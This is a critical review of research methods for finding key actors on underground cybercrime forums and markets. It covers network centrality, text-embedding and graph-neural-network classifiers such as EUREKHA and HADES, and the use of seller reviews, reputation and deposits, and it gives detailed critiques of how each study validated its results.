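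The researchers read the posts from the 80 accounts and found that all 80 were offering or asking for illegal goods and services. This shows the list was relevant, but it is a weak test of whether these people were key actors, since a novice asking where to buy malware would pass. The check was also not independent, because the researchers had selected the accounts themselves, partly for using words such as "booter". They report no similar check of the 205 rejected candidates, so there is no way to tell how much better the 80 were. They acknowledge that even manual analysis can't easily establish whether someone is involved in crime.

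### The gaming forum study

Hughes and colleagues adapted the same tools for MPGH, the forum about cheating in online games, where they had labelled 84 of about 84,000 active members as key actors. As well as regression, clustering and links to key actors, they used a neural network and a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. They also used trajectory modelling, a technique from criminology that groups people by how their activity rises and falls over time. One group posted heavily in the general section, peaked and then continued at a lower level. Of its 55 members, 17 (31%) were known key actors, compared with 49 of 589 (8%) in the best cluster.

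The six methods produced lists ranging from 13 people (links to key actors) to 468 (clustering). The team kept the 63 people identified by at least three methods. Of these, 49 passed a vocabulary check similar to the one for HackForums and became the study's predicted key actors. Requiring four methods to agree would have left 29 people, of whom 24 passed the check.

Agreement between methods is less convincing than it sounds, because all six were trained on or compared with the same 84 labels and most used the same measures of activity. The vocabulary check also compares people only with key actors the team already knew, and it uses no evidence from outside the forum. Hughes and colleagues note that topic analysis may miss new or uncommon terms, so someone selling a new kind of tool could fail the check.

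In the study, the apparent importance of a measure depended on the model, which is a reason for caution when explaining such models. In the regression, each extra point of h-index multiplied the odds by 1.23, much as on HackForums. In the random forest, however, the h-index ranked 30th out of 32 measures when the team shuffled each measure in turn among the accounts and recorded how much worse the predictions became. The number of posts about coding ranked first. In the neural network, changing the h-index had no overall effect, while raising reputation steadily increased the prediction, with a larger rise between scores of 100 and 1,000.

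These results can all be correct, because several related measures may contain the same information and a model may use only one of them. A single regression is therefore not enough to conclude that popular threads make someone a key actor.

### Adding topics to PageRank, and predicting reputation

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *HackerRank*, used a modified form of topic-specific PageRank to include the content of posts in the ranking. Ordinary PageRank gives each account an equal starting share, while the topic-specific version gives more to accounts that write about a chosen subject. Suppose that only D writes about malware in the four-account network, so all the starting shares go to D. D's score rises from 0.04 to 0.15 and C's falls to zero, although nobody has replied to either of them. A drops slightly to 0.46 and remains first.

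On five underground forums, HackerRank increased the "coverage rate" by an average of 3.14% compared with network analysis alone and 16.19% compared with content analysis alone. The small first figure suggests that adding content analysis to network analysis improved coverage only slightly. The team validated the results by manually analysing the accounts that the system had identified as key hackers. This can show whether those accounts were correctly identified, but not how many key hackers the system missed.

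Paracha, Arshad and Khan (2023) present a system called INSPECT in *S. U. S. You're SUS!* and validate it against forum reputation. They tested it on HackForums' board for beginners, which had 74,659 users and 120,454 posts. INSPECT first sorts posts into ten topics, and the researchers discarded four as irrelevant, leaving 57,207 posts. This filter looks too aggressive. One discarded topic includes the word "fud", short for "fully undetectable", which Pastrana and colleagues treat as a sign of offensive tools. One example of an irrelevant post is an offer to help someone with a remote-access trojan.

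INSPECT then calculates five kinds of centrality for each person and uses linear regression to predict the person's reputation from them. This predicted reputation is the person's "influence score". The scores barely match the real reputations. The ten people with the highest influence scores scored between 118 and 216, but nine of them had reputations between −17 and 4, and the other had 650. The ten people with the highest reputations, all above 1,800, had influence scores of only 36 to 56.

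Paracha and colleagues take this as proof that reputation is a poor guide to influence. That may be true, but their experiment can't show it. They trained the model to predict reputation, so the obvious explanation for a large mismatch is that the model predicts badly. Its fit was only 0.01, presumably on the usual scale where 1 is perfect, and its typical error was 212 points. The researchers list the lack of ground truth as a limitation, and without ground truth there is little reason to trust the influence scores over the votes.

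### Do the scores just reward talking?

The objection that centrality favours people who communicate a lot is at least partly right. When Pastrana and colleagues divided the 113 known key actors into five groups, the 24 people in the least active group averaged 413 posts and an h-index of 5, while the five in the most active group averaged 18,086 posts and an h-index of 54. In the clustering of the whole forum, 28 of the 113 fell into groups whose members averaged about 110 posts or fewer, so an analyst who read only the three most active groups would miss them.

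The h-index has this problem because it can't exceed the number of threads a person has started. Dogwood, the invented expert from the previous section who writes working attack code, has started six threads, so Dogwood's h-index is at most 6. Under the HackForums regression, this multiplies the odds by at most 2.9. If Birch, who has started 300 threads of guides and advice, has an h-index of 40, the factor is over 1,200. This is one reason some researchers rank people by skill instead.

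A model trained on labelled accounts can discount idle talk. In the HackForums regression, each gaming post reduced the odds of being a key actor by about 0.6%, so Elm's 900 replies about games would multiply those odds by about 0.005. The h-index also kept a clear effect in a model that already included the number of posts in each section, so it must measure something besides volume. Part of that effect may come from how researchers find key actors, since popular threads are the easiest to notice. Centrality alone does not distinguish gaming from malware, so a model can discount idle talk only if it also includes what people write about.

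*Missing the mark?* (Gnielka, Reichel and colleagues, 2024) compares centrality with harm more directly. It uses police-seized databases from two dark-web forums for sharing child sexual abuse material. The databases include private messages but lack some deleted posts. In-degree, the number of members who replied to a person, can differ greatly from posting volume. On one forum, a member with 312 public posts was among the top five by in-degree, while another with 3,814 was not. The researchers also counted the links each person posted, as a rough measure of how much abuse material they shared. The correlation between this count and in-degree was 0.51 on one forum and 0.56 on the other. On the second forum, none of the most central people in the public network were among those who posted the most links publicly.

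These forums may work differently from hacking forums, but given this result, it seems reasonable to expect in general that central people are more likely to matter and that a list of the most central people will still miss many of the worst offenders.

The HackForums and MPGH studies don't report how PageRank or the h-index compares with ranking accounts by number of posts alone. Researchers could help show whether these measures are worth using on hacking forums by counting the known key actors in, say, the top 1,000 accounts of each ranking. If PageRank or the h-index found no more than post counts did, the extra calculation would be pointless.

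### What private messages change

Private messages are a harder test, because deals often move there and scores based on public posts don't capture them. *Are active users the most central to hacker social networks?* (Smirnova, Hyslip and Holt, 2025) compared the public and private networks of 1,313 users on a popular hacker forum, using 19,862 public posts and 1,738 private messages. It estimated how central users were in the private network from how central they were in the public one. According to Gnielka and colleagues, the study found that the two channels differed in how many members used them and how active those members were, and suggested that people use them for different purposes. The private data averages little more than one message per user, so a few conversations could change someone's position considerably.

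Forum members' private and public connections can overlap very little. *Under the Underground* examined leaked databases from Nulled and two German-language forums for stolen payment cards. At most 3% of the connections people made through private messages also appeared in public as replies to the other person's threads. The figure depends on this strict definition of a public connection. On one of the German forums, about half of the people who messaged each other privately had also commented in the same thread at some point.

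Gnielka and colleagues found more overlap, although 81% of private connections on one forum and 57% on the other still had no public counterpart. But most people who were central in the private network were also central in the public one, which is what matters for finding key actors. Of the top 10% of people by in-degree in the private network, 74% on the first forum and 93% on the second were also in the top 10% of the public network.

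A long public list therefore includes most of the people who are central in the private network, but also many who are not. The public networks were much larger, so the public top 10% contained about 1,400 people on the first forum and 1,200 on the second who weren't in the private top 10%. A short list is riskier to rely on. On the first forum, the most central person in the public network wasn't among the top three in the private one, and one of the two administrators was among the five most central people only in the private network.

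Gnielka and colleagues conclude that police who rely on public posts are still broadly "on the mark", because adding private messages hardly changes the overall ranking. I don't find this argument very strong, because public connections made up 82% of the combined network on one forum and 94% on the other, so the combined ranking was almost bound to resemble the public one. The researchers themselves say that people who are central only in private messages may deserve separate attention.

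*Dark Web Dialogues* (Hoheisel, Meurs and colleagues, 2024) used Dutch police data to study people on a large hacking forum who shared contact details for outside messaging services. Those who received private messages from many others were more likely to have shared details for Jabber, an open messaging system. People with high reputations or high public centrality, measured by PageRank, were less likely to have done so. This suggests that reputation and public centrality tend to underrate some people who are in demand privately. The study's networks included only posts and messages containing contact details, so they give a partial picture of who was talking to whom.

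Public data can give some idea of where private contact is happening. *Under the Underground* trained a random forest to predict which public posts would lead to private messages, using each post's words and measures such as the number of replies and the author's centrality. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.77. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen post that led to a message above one that did not, so random guessing would give 0.5. Centrality was among the most informative single measures, but the words as a group predicted better than all the other measures combined.

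When the researchers trained the model on one German forum and tested it on the other, the AUC fell to 0.60. An analyst would therefore need leaked messages from the same forum to get useful predictions. Even then, the model can only predict which posts are likely to attract private messages. It can't identify who sends them, so it can't reconstruct the private network or show who is central in it.

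## Classifying accounts with text embeddings and graph neural networks

Measures such as the h-index ignore most of what people write. Since 2018, researchers have also trained classifiers that combine the text of an account's posts with its connections to other accounts. One such system, EUREKHA, reached an F1 score of 0.870 on HackForums, and it outperforms earlier systems mainly because it handles text better. HADES, a 2026 system from some of the same researchers, needs no labels, but there is little evidence that the groups it finds are real rather than artifacts of its method.

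### Turning an account into numbers

Both systems first turn each account into a single text. In HADES, which Hassane Amadou and colleagues built, the text starts with metadata such as the username, reputation score and number of posts. The account's threads come next, then its replies, with markers showing where each part begins. A cleaning step replaces every link, quotation and block of source code with a placeholder word and deletes characters outside the Latin alphabet. This shortens the text but can remove the best evidence. If Dogwood, the invented expert from earlier sections, posted working attack code, the model would receive only the word "CODE" in its place.

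The next problem is length. BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that both systems use, accepts at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Birch, the invented guide writer, has 300 threads and 6,000 replies. At 8 tokens per thread title and 30 per reply, that makes about 182,000 tokens. There are several ways to fit this into BERT:

- **Truncation** keeps the first 512 tokens and drops the rest. For Birch, that means the metadata, about 60 thread titles and no replies at all.
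- **Splitting** cuts the history into about 360 pieces, embeds each one and averages the results. Nothing is lost outright, but if only three pieces are about selling malware, they make up less than 1% of the average.
- **Topic summaries** replace a long history with the words typical of its main subjects. They are short and cover everything, but "crypter" in a summary doesn't show whether the person sells crypters or keeps asking how to use them.

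Amadou and colleagues used topic summaries in EUREKHA, extracting each user's topics with a program called BERTopic. This let them try several versions of the text for the same account. The HADES paper doesn't explain how it fits long histories into BERT. If it truncates them, the most active members' replies don't reach the model.

The limit is specific to BERT. Qwen2.5, the language model that HADES uses for a later step, accepts 128,000 tokens, enough for about 70% of Birch's history and all of Dogwood's. Hassane Amadou and colleagues say they used smaller models for the embeddings because of computing costs.

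BERT turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "crack" gets different numbers in "crack this password" and "a crack in my screen". **Mean pooling** then averages these lists to give one list for the whole text:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and $h_i$ is the list for token *i*. If a text had two tokens, with lists (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), its embedding would be (0.6, 0.4).

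HADES uses BERT as Google trained it. EUREKHA fine-tunes BERT by training it further on labelled accounts, so that the embeddings of key actors differ more from those of other accounts. Fine-tuning makes the embeddings more useful for identifying key actors, but it also builds any mistakes in the labels into them.

### One round of a graph neural network

A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each account, such as its text embedding. In each round, it averages the lists of an account's neighbours and combines the result with the account's own list. A common version of the update is

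$$h_v' = \sigma\left(W_1 h_v + W_2\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\right)$$

where $h_v$ is the list for account *v* and $N(v)$ is the set of accounts connected to it. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights that the network learns from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.

In an example with three accounts, Q and R have both replied to P but not to each other. Each account has two numbers. The first reflects talk about malware, and the second reflects talk about games. To keep the arithmetic easy, both weights are one half and there is no $\sigma$.

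| Account | What it posts | Before | Neighbours' average | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Malware advertisements | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.15, 0.55) | (0.525, 0.325) |
| Q | Short replies to P, such as "sent you a message" | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.55, 0.15) |
| R | Mostly posts about games | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Q wrote almost nothing but now has a higher malware number than P. The higher number is helpful if Q is P's quiet business partner but misleading if Q is a customer, and the calculation is the same in both cases. Training reduces the problem because the network can learn to give more weight to an account's own text. A second round would include neighbours of neighbours, so some of R's gaming would reach Q through P.

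### KADetector and typed links

The reply networks in the previous section contain only accounts and replies. For KADetector, Zhang and colleagues built a network with six kinds of point: users, threads, replies, comments, forum sections and topics. Seven kinds of link connect them. For example, users are linked to the threads, replies and comments they write, and threads are linked to their sections and topics. The topics come from topic analysis of the threads.

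A **meta-path** is a template for a route through this network from one user to another. KADetector has eight, including these:

| Route | Two users are connected if they |
|---|---|
| user – thread – section – thread – user | started threads in the same section |
| user – thread – topic – thread – user | started threads about the same topic |
| user – reply – thread – reply – user | replied in the same thread |
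| user – reply – thread – topic – thread – reply – user | replied in threads about the same topic |

Typed links can directly connect people who never talk to each other, such as two competitors selling similar account-cracking tools. An ordinary reply network can place these sellers far apart because they may have no reason to reply to each other.

KADetector uses random walks to turn the network into numbers. It takes ten 80-step walks from each point, choosing each step at random from the links that the templates allow. It can switch templates during a walk, whereas earlier software could follow only one, so a single walk might go from one user to a second who answers similar questions, and then to a third who sells the same thing as the second. The system then gives each point 128 numbers, adjusted so that points that often appear close together on walks get similar numbers. A support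 vector machine, a standard classifier, then fits a boundary between the numbers of key actors and those of everyone else.

On HackForums, this gave an F1 score of 0.775. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on simpler inputs. It scored 0.552 with word counts from people's threads, 0.524 with four basic relations between users, and 0.622 with both. The random walks therefore added more than combining the two simpler inputs did, which suggested that further gains were most likely to come from links. But word counts are a crude way to represent text, and the comparison didn't include a good language model.

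The result also depended on having many labelled accounts. The walk-based method scored 0.773 when trained on 90% of the labelled accounts, but only 0.580 when trained on 10%, or about 380 accounts.

The test was probably easier than real use would be. Zhang and colleagues drew 4,000 users from those who had posted threads in the hacking and premium sellers' areas, and spent three months labelling them. Their criteria included posting more than once a day and having a reputation above 500. The annotators agreed on more than 95% of the accounts. The team discarded the other 168, presumably the borderline cases, which left 892 key actors and 2,940 others. An analyst working on a whole forum can't discard borderline accounts, and most of the forum's accounts come from outside these two areas.

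### From graph networks to EUREKHA

*Key Player Identification in Underground Forums over Attributed Heterogeneous Information Network Embedding* (2019) describes the next system, iDetective, which builds a separate graph of users for each meta-path. One graph connects people who write about the same topic, and another connects people who reply in the same threads. A graph neural network runs on each graph and produces a list of numbers for every user. An attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each graph and merges each user's lists into one. The team tested iDetective on HackForums and Nulled.

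*Learning to Detect* (2021) combined a graph neural network with BERT text embeddings. Its graph connects users in several ways, including through private conversations and group discussions. The system was 82% accurate on Iron March, but this is weak evidence about cybercrime because Iron March is a neo-Nazi forum. A bigger problem is that the labels are probably circular, because the researchers calculated them from a score for the quality and quantity of each person's involvement.

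EUREKHA, which followed in 2024, fine-tunes BERT on the text version of each account and passes the resulting embeddings to a graph neural network. Amadou and colleagues reran the two earlier systems and compared them with EUREKHA on the HackForums accounts they had labelled themselves.

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| KADetector | 0.729 |
| iDetective | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuned BERT alone | 0.843 |
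| Fine-tuned BERT with a graph neural network | 0.870 |

(The 0.775 for iDetective happens to match the score that Zhang and colleagues reported for KADetector on different labels.)

The full system's F1 is 0.095 higher than iDetective's. Fine-tuned BERT alone accounts for 0.068 of this gain, or about 70%, and the graph adds the other 0.027. This split depends on the order, since the graph might have accounted for more of the gain if it had been added before the text model. Still, BERT had no information about who replied to whom, and it beat both systems designed around such connections. Much of the information in the connections is probably also in the text, because people who trade malware with each other also write about it.

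The graph improves the results only slightly. If the team held back a fifth of its accounts for testing, the test set would contain about 160 key hackers. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.843 would mean finding about 134 of them, and 0.870 would mean finding about 138. A different random split of the accounts could easily change a result by four hackers.

The labels may also favour the text model, because the reviewers chose key hackers by reading posts and could easily have missed people whose influence comes from their contacts. If BERT receives the reputation score and post count along with the posts, some of its gain may come from those numbers rather than from language. A fair test would remove the metadata and measure how much performance falls, preferably on accounts labelled using evidence from outside the forum.

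As of December 2026, nobody outside the original team appears to have published a re-test of EUREKHA. The HADES paper cites EUREKHA but does not re-run it. A re-test should be feasible, since Amadou and colleagues released their code and other academics can get HackForums data through CrimeBB. It would need either the original labels or new ones.

### HADES: groups without labels

HADES doesn't use labels. It groups similar accounts and leaves an analyst to decide which groups matter. After embedding each account, it compresses the embedding to 50 numbers and runs a clustering program called HDBSCAN, which finds areas where many points lie close together and keeps the groups that remain intact as the definition of "close" gets stricter. Unlike k-means, which Pastrana and colleagues used on HackForums, HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of groups to be set in advance and can leave out accounts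 that don't fit any group. HADES requires each group to have at least five members.

Qwen2.5 then labels each group in one to four words, based on text from 20 randomly chosen members. The system repeats this five times per group to check that the labels are consistent.

Hassane Amadou and colleagues used HADES with BERT embeddings and found 56 groups on HackForums, 86 on Cracked (a market for cracked software and stolen passwords) and 52 on BreachForums (where people distribute leaked databases). The largest groups are general, such as "Lounge" on Cracked, which has 289,820 accounts. More than 80% of the groups on Cracked and BreachForums have fewer than 100 members, and one on BreachForums, "Ransomware Groups", has only 16, which an analyst could read in a few days. HADES doesn't rank the members, so it can only narrow the search for key actors.

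The paper also makes the bolder claim that HADES can identify communities up to a year before connection-based methods do. The idea is reasonable because people often write about a subject before they meet others who share their interest. However, the evidence for this claim, and for the groups in general, has serious gaps.

#### Tidy clusters

Most of the evaluation measures how neat the groups are. The silhouette score compares an account's average distance to its own group, *a*, with its average distance to the nearest other group, *b*:

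$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

BERT's score on HackForums is 0.423, which corresponds to an account that is on average 42% closer to members of its own group than to members of the next nearest group. That is fairly good separation, but the score only measures how well the embeddings are separated, and it could be just as high if BERT separated people who write in capital letters from people who don't.

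According to the paper's text, BERT embeddings beat both T5 and All-MiniLM-L6 on most measures. In the results table, BERT has the best silhouette score on all three forums but also the worst Dunn index, which compares the smallest gap between groups with the width of the widest group. The text also reports that BERT has the highest result on a third measure, 2,502.45 on BreachForums, but in the table that is the result for All-MiniLM-L6, and BERT's is 219.53.

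The choice of model also changes the groups. T5 finds 39 groups on HackForums and BERT finds 56, and the two often divide people differently. If the groups were clear features of the forum, different models should find roughly the same ones.

#### Group sizes that don't add up

The group sizes reported for HackForums were probably calculated from rounded percentages, though the paper doesn't mention this. The largest group has 260,470 members, and the next nine are exactly 50%, 11%, 10%, 9%, 8%, 7.5%, 7.5%, 7% and 6% of that, to the nearest person. The ten smallest groups follow the same pattern, down to one with 260 members, or 0.1%. Real counts would almost never come out this way.

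The BreachForums groups leave out most of the forum's 119,260 members. The ten largest contain 29,288 accounts, and none of the other 42 can have more than 54 members, so the total is at most 31,556. HDBSCAN may have left out the rest as outliers, or the team may have excluded them for writing too little. The difference matters to an analyst because an expert with unusual interests is the kind of person a clustering program would treat as an outlier.

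The naming procedure doesn't fit the small groups either. Five samples of 20 are supposed to cover 100 different people per group, which is impossible for groups with fewer than 100 members. One evaluator checked whether the names matched the posts, but the paper doesn't report how often they did. The instructions given to Qwen2.5 also describe the posts as coming from an underground forum and include "Credential Theft & Account Fraud" as an example answer, which may encourage sinister names.

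#### The comparison with Louvain

To test early detection, the team followed 16,111 active HackForums users from 2017 to 2019 and compared HADES with Louvain, a standard method for finding groups in a network. Louvain tries to maximise modularity, which is high when members of the same group have more connections to each other than chance would produce:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

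For each group *c*, $L_c$ is the number of connections between its members, $d_c$ is the sum of its members' connection counts, and *m* is the number of connections in the whole network. The first fraction is the share of all connections that fall inside the group, and the squared term is the share expected by chance.

In 2017, Louvain left more than a third of the users in groups of one, while HADES produced no such groups. Both results follow from how the programs work, although the paper treats them as a success for HADES. An account with no connections adds nothing to *Q* in any group, so Louvain leaves it on its own. HADES can't produce a group of one because its minimum group size is five. It would be more useful to compare the number of users Louvain left in groups of one with the number HADES left out as outliers, but the paper doesn't give the second number for 2017.

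The main example of early detection is a group of 3,966 people that Louvain found in 2019. Of these, 3,416 had been on their own in 2017. HADES had already put 52.94% of "these users" in a group called "Hacking & Security" in 2017. (The paper's "up to a year" is hard to reconcile with these dates.)

How impressive the 53% is depends on how many other people were in the 2017 group. If that group contained half of all 16,111 users, a random selection would have done about as well, but if it contained only 5%, HADES did far better than chance. The paper also doesn't report how many members of the 2017 group never joined the later one, so an analyst can't tell how many false predictions would have come with the correct ones. The later group included almost a quarter of the users in the study, so the example doesn't show that HADES can find small, hidden groups early.

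Louvain is also only one of many methods that HADES could be compared with. *Understand your shady neighborhood* (Manatova, DeVries and Samtani, 2024) compared 18 methods on five English-language hacker forums. Louvain gave consistent results, but methods that grow a group outwards from its neighbours tended to do better. This study too had no ground truth and relied on several measures of group quality, so its ranking is tentative, but it suggests that HADES should be compared with a stronger method.

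#### What would confirm the groups

Hassane Amadou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth and that shared interests don't prove collaboration. They give the example of a group called "Exploit Kit Developers", which contains both someone who published a full tutorial on building a remote-access trojan and a beginner asking how to hide one from antivirus software. An analyst who took the group's name literally would mistake the beginner for a developer.

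Leaked private messages would be a good way to check whether the groups reflect real relationships. If they do, two members of the same group should message each other more often than two equally active people who post on the same boards but belong to different groups. In an easier test, readers would see posts from several members of one group and one outsider, and try to pick out the outsider. To test early detection, the researchers could publish predictions based on one year's posts, count how many came true the next year, and compare that with the results of a simple rule such as "people who post on the same board". The HADES paper doesn't include any of these tests.

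EUREKHA is also limited to English. Its preprocessing deletes non-Latin characters, which would remove nearly all of a Russian post, and it was tested only on HackForums, an English-language forum. Mischinger and colleagues compared sentence-embedding models on a multilingual criminal forum and used them to help analysts follow topics in languages they don't speak. Such models should make multilingual versions of these systems possible, although identifying important actors is harder than sorting posts by topic.

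### Asking a language model directly

A simpler approach would be to give a large language model an account's whole history and ask whether the account belongs to a key actor. Unlike a graph neural network or a BERT embedding, the model could cite the posts it based its answer on, and an analyst could check them. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this on forum accounts.

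Researchers have recently used language models for smaller decisions about single threads or posts. Jeannot and colleagues applied them to crypter threads, and Hoheisel and colleagues applied them to opening posts on Nulled.

A model that classifies most posts correctly can still misclassify many of the people who wrote them. Suppose it wrongly classifies 5% of harmless opening posts as criminal. If the errors are independent, a person who starts 20 harmless threads has a 64% chance of having at least one classified as criminal ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Flagging everyone with at least one such post would therefore include many active but harmless people. Requiring several such posts would reduce this problem, but would also exclude experts who rarely start threads.

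*Enhancing Hacktivist Threat Actor Profiling on Telegram Using Large Language Models*, a thesis about politically motivated hackers, comes closest to direct profiling. It uses a language model to extract people, tools, targets and affiliations from Telegram messages and stores them in a graph. A language model then writes a profile of each actor from the stored connections. This helps an analyst summarise what is known about an actor, but choosing which of several hundred thousand forum accounts to profile is a different task.

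## Finding sellers, developers and technical experts

Analysts often want to find one kind of key actor rather than all of them. A bank may look for people who sell its customers' card numbers, while an antivirus company may look for people who write new malware. The evidence is best for sellers, because customers review them and some markets publish their sales. It is weakest for technical experts, because forum posts show which topics they discuss but rarely how skilled they are.

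### Card-fraud sellers and their customers' reviews

On carding forums, where people trade stolen payment card data, customers' comments are better evidence of whether the cards work than sellers' advertisements. *Identifying top sellers in underground economy using deep learning-based sentiment analysis* (Li and Chen, 2014) used these comments to find the top sellers on a Russian forum. The system gathered data by snowball sampling, which starts with a few known examples and follows links to others. It then sorted the threads and used sentiment analysis to estimate whether each customer's comment was positive or negative.

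Li, Chen and Nunamaker (2016), in *Identifying and Profiling Key Sellers in Cyber Carding Community*, tested a fuller system, AZSecure, on eight forums. It uses reviews to identify sellers and topic analysis of their advertisements to profile them by product type, payment options and contact methods. This separates how good a seller is from what they sell, which a single "key actor" score can't do.

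AZSecure's average F1 score was about 0.8 to 0.9 on recognising advertisement threads, classifying reviews and profiling sellers. These scores are for separate steps, and errors accumulate across them. If a program finds 85% of the advertisement threads and correctly classifies 85% of the reviews in them, it handles only about 72% of all the reviews correctly. In a case study, the system picked out a famous seller connected to the theft of card data from the retailer Target. That is encouraging, but it can't show how many large, less famous sellers the system missed.

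Reviews are also hard to interpret. Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, studied Reddit comments about sellers on dark-web markets. Two people who classified the same comments as positive or negative agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.58), partly because of slang and nicknames. Standard sentiment programs did so badly that the researchers classified the comments by hand. A program such as AZSecure, which is trained on forum language, should do better.

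No program can fix dishonest reviews, and Jeannot and colleagues report that some fraudulent crypter sellers invent theirs. *Identifying High Quality Carding Services in Underground Economy* (2016) notes that many carding services are "rippers", or frauds, so most criminals rely on a few good ones. To find these, it again analyses reviews, using a topic model that learns which subjects go with good or bad service. This helps with frauds whose victims complain, but less with those who write their own positive reviews.

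### Predicting which sellers will succeed

Police would like to identify which sellers will succeed before they do. Boekhout, Blokland and Takes (2024), in *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success*, tested whether a forum's reply network could help. They studied Evolution, a dark-web market for drugs and stolen card data that operated from January 2014 to March 2015. Evolution had over four thousand sellers and a forum with more than half a million posts. Unusually, it also had public sales counts, so the researchers could check their predictions against sales instead of opinions.

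The researchers built 15 networks, one for each month, each using all posts up to that point. An arrow runs from a later poster to an earlier one if their posts in a thread are at most ten posts and one month apart. As in the HackForums network, everyone who replies also has an arrow to the person who started the thread. Quicker replies make stronger connections. The researchers didn't use the text of the posts, so the method would still work if people encrypted their messages.

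For each network, the researchers calculated in-degree, closeness (how few steps separate an account from everyone else), betweenness and PageRank. They compared these with three simple counts: posts written, threads started, and "topic engagement", the total replies to threads a person started. For each measure, they took the top 20% of forum users and counted how many of the top 20% of sellers were among them.

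Topic engagement did best overall. It found up to two-thirds of the top sellers by sales so far, compared with the 20% expected from picking a fifth of users at random. It found somewhat fewer of the top sellers by future sales. Betweenness came close from July 2014 onwards. Two other network measures, in-degree and closeness, generally did worse than all three simple counts.

Such a list is still far too long to investigate. In a hypothetical market with 10,000 users and 1,000 sellers, the top fifth of sellers would be 200 people. A list of 2,000 users that included two-thirds of those 200 would contain about 133 top sellers, or one in 15 people flagged. Boekhout and colleagues acknowledge that investigating 20% of users would probably take more resources than police have.

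Betweenness is useful because it finds sellers that topic engagement misses. About 11% of the top current sellers it found, and 16% of the top future sellers, were missing from the topic engagement list. Boekhout told Leiden University (2024) that some sellers post less often, "but when they do they connect different parts of the network". Among sellers with 10 to 100 posts, those found only by betweenness generally sold more than those found only by topic engagement. But most of the top sellers that both measures missed had posted very little, so no measure of forum activity can do much to find them.

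The researchers' short lists give little support to their bolder claim that high betweenness comes before success and could serve as an early warning. In September 2014, the top 25 users by betweenness and the top 25 by topic engagement together included 40 people. Eight of them were among the top fifth of sellers by future sales, but seven of those were already in the top fifth by past sales. Only the eighth, who came from the betweenness list, was identified before becoming a top seller.

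The main results have the same weakness, because "future sales" include the later sales of people who were already successful. A better test would look only at sellers with few or no sales at the time of the prediction. Boekhout and colleagues say it is still unclear how early the method can predict success. They also warn that the network measures depend on settings such as the ten-post limit, which police couldn't tune on a market that hides its sales.

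Cuevas and Christin give another reason for caution. They studied eight dark-web markets from 2011 to 2023, including Evolution, and trained random forests to predict each seller's final revenue quartile. Accuracy was over 40% a fifth of the way through a market's life and mostly over 60% two-fifths of the way through, compared with 25% for guessing. Early revenue was the best predictor of later revenue. When they trained the model on seven markets and tested it on the eighth, an average of 88% of the sellers it placed in the top quartile belonged there, and it identified 71% of all top-quartile sellers.

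Adding forum data hardly changed accuracy on Hansa and Nemesis, the two markets where the researchers tried it. They found small sellers who advertised constantly and built large networks, and large sellers whom nobody on the forums mentioned.

The two studies are compatible because Boekhout and colleagues assume that analysts can't see sales, while Cuevas and Christin ask what forum data add when analysts can estimate sales. Forum activity therefore seems to be a useful substitute for sales figures but to add little when they are available. Most underground forums publish no sales figures, so analysts will often have to rely on forum activity. However, both studies mostly concern markets where drugs are a major product, and neither included a test on a hacking forum.

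### What reputation and deposits signal

Buyers face the same problem as analysts, because they can't check a product before paying. *Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour* explains that sellers must therefore show visible signs of reliability. A sign is informative if honest sellers can produce it more easily than frauds can. Buyers of cybercrime products seem to judge the seller before the product. In *Go See a Specialist?*, van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues (2020) found that a seller's profile explained sales on anonymous markets better than the product's features did.

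Reputation is a better predictor of how long a seller will last than of how much they will earn. On seven of the eight markets that Cuevas and Christin studied, each extra point in a seller's average rating was associated with a 33% to 64% lower rate of leaving the market. But removing all the reputation measures from the revenue model lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Removing the revenue measures lowered it by 16 points, and removing both lowered it by 27. Reputation therefore contains some information about revenue, but most of it overlaps with sales. This overlap is expected because the reputation measures include the number of reviews, which the researchers also used to estimate sales.

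Crypter sales on exploit.in show how sellers acquire reputation. Jeannot and colleagues collected 491 threads from January 2020 to August 2025, with posts by 1,058 people. Buyers openly refuse to deal with sellers who have neither reputation nor a deposit, so new sellers offer discounts, or give established members free samples in return for public reviews. A reputation score built this way is evidence that a seller gave away a few working samples, but not that they wrote the software or that it will still work next month.

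Deposits are harder to fake because they cost money, but the amounts are modest. The paper gives the range as $500 to $1,500 in one place and $1,000 to $1,800 in another. By comparison, one crypter service charges $3,000 a month. A scammer who expects to cheat several customers could treat the deposit as a business expense. Moderators also demand deposits before reopening threads they closed, sometimes over complaints. A deposit can mean that a seller is serious, that somebody reported them, or both. An analyst who uses deposits as evidence should find out why the seller paid.

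Jeannot and colleagues also compared reputation with position in a network that joins people who post in the same threads. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares people's ranks, and Pearson's, which compares the actual values and is therefore more sensitive to extreme cases.

| Reputation compared with | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 0.245 | 0.106 |
| Betweenness | 0.145 | 0.501 |
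| PageRank | 0.204 | 0.455 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.257 | −0.003 |

The researchers conclude that reputation is more closely related to being a go-between (betweenness) than to having many connections. Only the Pearson correlations support this. The researchers consider Spearman correlations more suitable here because one person's reputation is far above everyone else's, and by Spearman, betweenness has the weakest relationship with reputation of the four measures. The data also include reputation scores only for people who started threads. The safest conclusion is that reputation and network position are weakly related on this forum, with a few striking exceptions.

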